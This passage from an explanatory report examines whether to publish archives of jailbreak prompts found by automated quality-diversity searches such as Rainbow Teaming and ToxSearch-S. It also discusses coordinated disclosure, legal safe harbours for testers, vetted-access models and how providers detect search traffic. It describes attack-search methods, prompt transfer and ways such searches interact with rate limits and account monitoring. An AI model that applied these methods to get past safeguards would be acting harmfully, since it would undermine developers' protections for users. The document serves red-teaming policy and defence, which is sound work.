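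The finished archive is the most directly useful to an attacker, who can copy a prompt from it without running a search or understanding why the prompt works. It becomes less useful as models change, and prompts evolved on one generation of Gemma mostly failed on the others. Publishing the target's replies along with the prompts adds a further risk, since a harmful reply may be usable without any model.

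### Whether defenders gain more

Developers need to know the whole range of weaknesses, because fixing one leaves the others open, while an attacker needs only one working prompt and may get it just by sending the same request many times.

Suppose a model has 20 separate weaknesses, and an attacker has an independent 10% chance of finding each one in a given month. The attacker then has an 88% chance of finding at least one. Fixing 15 of the weaknesses lowers that chance to 41%, and fixing 19 lowers it to 10%. Wide coverage therefore greatly reduces the developer's risk, but even fixing three quarters of the weaknesses leaves a 41% chance of a break-in each month.

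Unlike attackers, developers can also retrain the model on an archive and run the search before release, when nobody outside the company has access to the model. In the experiment by Samvelyan and colleagues, retraining on the archive lowered the success rate of a different attack method as well, from 14% to 0%.

These are good reasons to run a search but weaker reasons to publish its results. A developer can map weaknesses, retrain and test before release while keeping the archive private. Publishing the method extends those benefits to other developers and independent testers. Publishing the archive mainly helps people who want to check the study or train a similar model, but it also helps attackers.

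Another argument against releasing prompts is that those found on one model sometimes transfer to others. Even if a company fixes its own model before researchers publish an archive, the same prompts may still work on other companies' models.

Developers also cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. All four models in Samvelyan and colleagues' main comparison had public weights. A retrained version protects only the users who switch to it, and the old prompts keep working on the old copies. An attacker who holds the weights can train the model to stop refusing, so an archive adds little. But a customer talking to a shop's chatbot that runs on the same model can change only the prompt, so the archive is much more useful to them.

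Fixes arrive late and are often incomplete. A software patch usually fixes the reported vulnerability, whereas a new search can still find prompts that make a retrained model fail. A filter can block the exact prompts in a published archive within hours, but it may miss others that exploit the same weakness.

All three problems are much stronger reasons to withhold prompts that still work on a model in use than to withhold methods, which a capable attacker could reconstruct anyway.

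### What researchers have released

In an appendix on broader impact, Samvelyan and colleagues argue that two limitations of Rainbow Teaming make misuse less likely. The method needs far more computation than simpler attacks. Its search is also undirected, so it is unlikely to produce a prompt for one specific purpose, such as a fake news article about a particular public figure.

The argument from computation has weakened since 2024, because T-MAP found many working attacks with about a hundredth as many prompts per search. Samvelyan and colleagues' results partly support the second argument. Their search found far fewer working prompts when they aimed it at specific behaviours, although it still beat a method designed for specific requests.

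The paper shows excerpts of successful prompts, gives the instructions for its judge and evaluators, and points readers to a website with more prompts. Several of the researchers worked at Meta and most of the targets were Meta's models, so Meta presumably knew about those weaknesses before publication. The same reasoning doesn't cover the prompts that broke Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, or those that also worked on GPT-4o, because other organizations developed those models.

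The ToxSearch-S researchers were more cautious. They published the code but left the raw prompts out of the repository because they consider adversarial research "inherently dual-use" (*Distributed Quality-Diversity Search for Toxicity in Large Language Models*). Their ethics statement does not mention notifying Meta, whose Llama 3.1 8B was the target, in advance.

Leaving out the prompts only prevents casual copying. The search started from public collections of harmful questions and targeted a model with public weights, so anyone with a suitable graphics processor could rerun the published code and get a similar set of prompts in about half a day. The omission also prevents other researchers from checking whether the moderation service scored the replies correctly, or whether the species correspond to different kinds of attack. Sharing the prompts privately with researchers who agree to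 conditions would largely solve this problem.

### Reporting flaws before publishing them

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately, gives the owner time to fix it and then publishes. Anthropic has a similar policy. It requires researchers to notify it before they reveal a vulnerability and says it wants only to coordinate the timing, according to the January 2026 CyberScoop article *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

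Anthropic's policy also limits researchers to what is needed to prove that a vulnerability exists. This rule suits software bugs, which one demonstration can prove, but is a poor fit for a quality-diversity search, which deliberately continues after its first success. A tester who plans to send thousands of prompts would benefit from agreeing on the scope with the company beforehand.

An archive is also harder to report than a single bug, because a hundred working prompts may come from one weakness or from dozens, and some may have worked only by luck. A developer could act on the report much faster if the tester grouped prompts that seem to share a cause, retested each one several times, and recorded the exact model version.

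If a prompt works on several companies' models, the tester has to report it to all of them, and the companies may want to compare what they know. Uncertainty about antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors, can discourage them from doing so. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, discuss a proposed US bill that would help keep the law from deterring legitimate cooperation on AI security.

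### Legal protection for testers

A tester who attacks a company's model without permission may lose their account, face a lawsuit or, in some cases, risk prosecution. The most immediate obstacle is usually the company's terms of service. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes how leading companies' terms prohibit outside safety research, so researchers may not jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini even to assess threats to national security. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbour, a promise to protect testers who follow agreed rules.

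US criminal law is somewhat more accommodating. In 2022 the Department of Justice directed prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. According to Krebs on Security (2022), legal experts quickly noted that defendants cannot rely on the policy in court and that it does not protect them from civil suits. The policy defines good-faith research as work on a security flaw or vulnerability, so a search for toxic replies or bad medical advice may not qualify. Ilona Cohen, the chief legal and policy officer of HackerOne, told CyberScoop that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

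A separate rule in US copyright law forbids breaking technical protections on copyrighted works. The US Copyright Office concluded that this rule does not apply to several common ways of testing AI systems, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*. That conclusion helps testers respond to some legal threats, but the Office did not grant an exemption, and other testing techniques may still be legally risky.

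In January 2026, HackerOne, which connects businesses with outsiders who look for security flaws, introduced the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a standard promise that AI companies can adopt. A company that adopts it agrees not to sue or report good-faith testers, even those who bypass its technical protections, and exempts them from terms of service that would restrict their testing. If someone else sues a tester, the company will help make it known that the research was in good faith. In return, testers must avoid harming anyone and use what they learn mainly to make the system safer. They may break the rules if they withhold results until the company pays or copy a system to build a competing product.

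Companies choose whether to make this promise, and each can make it only for its own systems. This is a particular limitation for evolutionary search, which may use one company's model as the mutator, another's as the target and a third's as the judge. A promise from the target's developer does not change the other two companies' terms.

New US state laws on advanced AI do not explicitly protect researchers who carry out authorised security testing. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) reviewed ten bills in seven states. By August 2026, four had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. All ten regulate large developers and create no offences for researchers, but none contains a safe harbour for authorised testing.

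Disclose.io, which campaigns for security researchers on its blog, expects the bills to affect testers indirectly. Most of the bills require developers to plan for catastrophic cyberattacks, typically those that cause more than 50 or 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Ordinary tests fall far below these thresholds, but developers must limit the capabilities that could lead to such an attack, which gives them one more reason to refuse an ambiguous request from a legitimate tester. In a prompt search, the mutator would then refuse to write test prompts. Disclose.io presents this as an inference, and notes that companies were refusing such requests before the bills were drafted. Connecticut's law is the most favourable to testers, because it defines a cyberattack as access without authorisation, which excludes authorised tests.

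The British government plans to add a defence for researchers to the Computer Misuse Act, the country's 1990 law against hacking. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* (May 2026) cites people briefed on the plans, who said the defence would cover only scanning internet-connected systems, and only by British nationals with an accreditation that about 300 people hold. A researcher who found an apparent flaw would have to stop without confirming that it was real.

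Trying prompts on a chatbot is not scanning in the usual sense, so this defence would probably not help someone running a prompt search. Researchers would also have to run the tests personally, and the plans do not cover tests run by AI systems. The government reportedly worries that a broad defence would also legally protect criminals. The Home Office told The Record that it was still refining the proposal.

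### Access for vetted testers

A company that promises not to sue a tester can still close the tester's account. *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming* therefore proposes a technical safe harbour as well as a legal one, to protect good-faith research from suspensions and similar measures.

The largest companies have mostly chosen their own testers. OpenAI selects a network of outside red teamers through applications. According to CyberScoop, it commissions the tests and decides who works on them, and some members contribute as little as five to ten hours a year. *Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation* argues that company access programmes cannot replace independent research. It criticises them for being underfunded, representing too little of the research community and depending on the companies' interests.

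Other programmes give vetted people more freedom to use a model for security work. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes a pilot that the company started in February 2026. In April it added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a more permissive model for a limited group of security vendors, organisations and researchers. Users have to prove their identity and can apply for higher levels of access, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) states that access should grow with trust, validation and safeguards. A permissive model could help a tester whose usual mutator refuses to write attacks, but permission to use it for security work does not by itself authorise the tester to attack the model.

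In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to an entire model, Claude Mythos Preview. Only selected organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, received it, so that they could look for vulnerabilities in their own products first, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026). Willison's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026) reported that the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. After the selected organisations had had a head start of about two months, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use in June, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

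Researchers with a new archive could do something similar by giving it first to the developers whose models it breaks. They would have less control than Anthropic did, because a company can withdraw access to a model on its servers, while anyone who receives a file of prompts can pass it on. A head start also helps less when the flaw is in a language model. A software maker can patch particular bugs in two months, but a model retrained in that time may still be vulnerable to the next search.

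### What providers can do about search traffic

A company that runs a model for its customers can look for signs of a search in their traffic. A search typically sends hundreds or thousands of related prompts, many of which the model refuses or a safety classifier flags. Each prompt may look minor by itself, so an account's history is more informative. The company can then ask the customer about the purpose of the work, apply stricter filters or suspend the account. It can also use the prompts it catches as red-teaming data to retrain its model.

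A rate limit caps the number of requests an account can make in a given period, so it slows every search, including those nobody has detected. At 200 requests a day, a search with 2,000 evaluations takes ten days. The delay gives the company's staff time to investigate, but it slows honest testers just as much.

False alarms are a serious problem for account monitoring because so few customers run attacks. Suppose 100 out of a million accounts are running hostile searches, and a monitoring system flags 90% of those and 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 90 attackers and about 1,000 innocent customers, so roughly 92% of the flags would be wrong. Some of those customers would be researchers or companies checking their own products. A person should therefore review a flagged account before the company suspends it, and a register of approved testers would prevent some false alarms.

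Monitoring also affects who gets access to the more permissive models. OpenAI may limit access where it knows less about the user, the environment or the purpose of a request, according to SecurityBrief. Testers therefore give up some privacy to use these models, which may be hard to accept for those who handle a client's confidential systems.

A developer that releases a model's weights gives up these options, because people can run the model on their own computers and send it as many prompts as they like. The developer's best opportunity to find and fix weaknesses is before the release.
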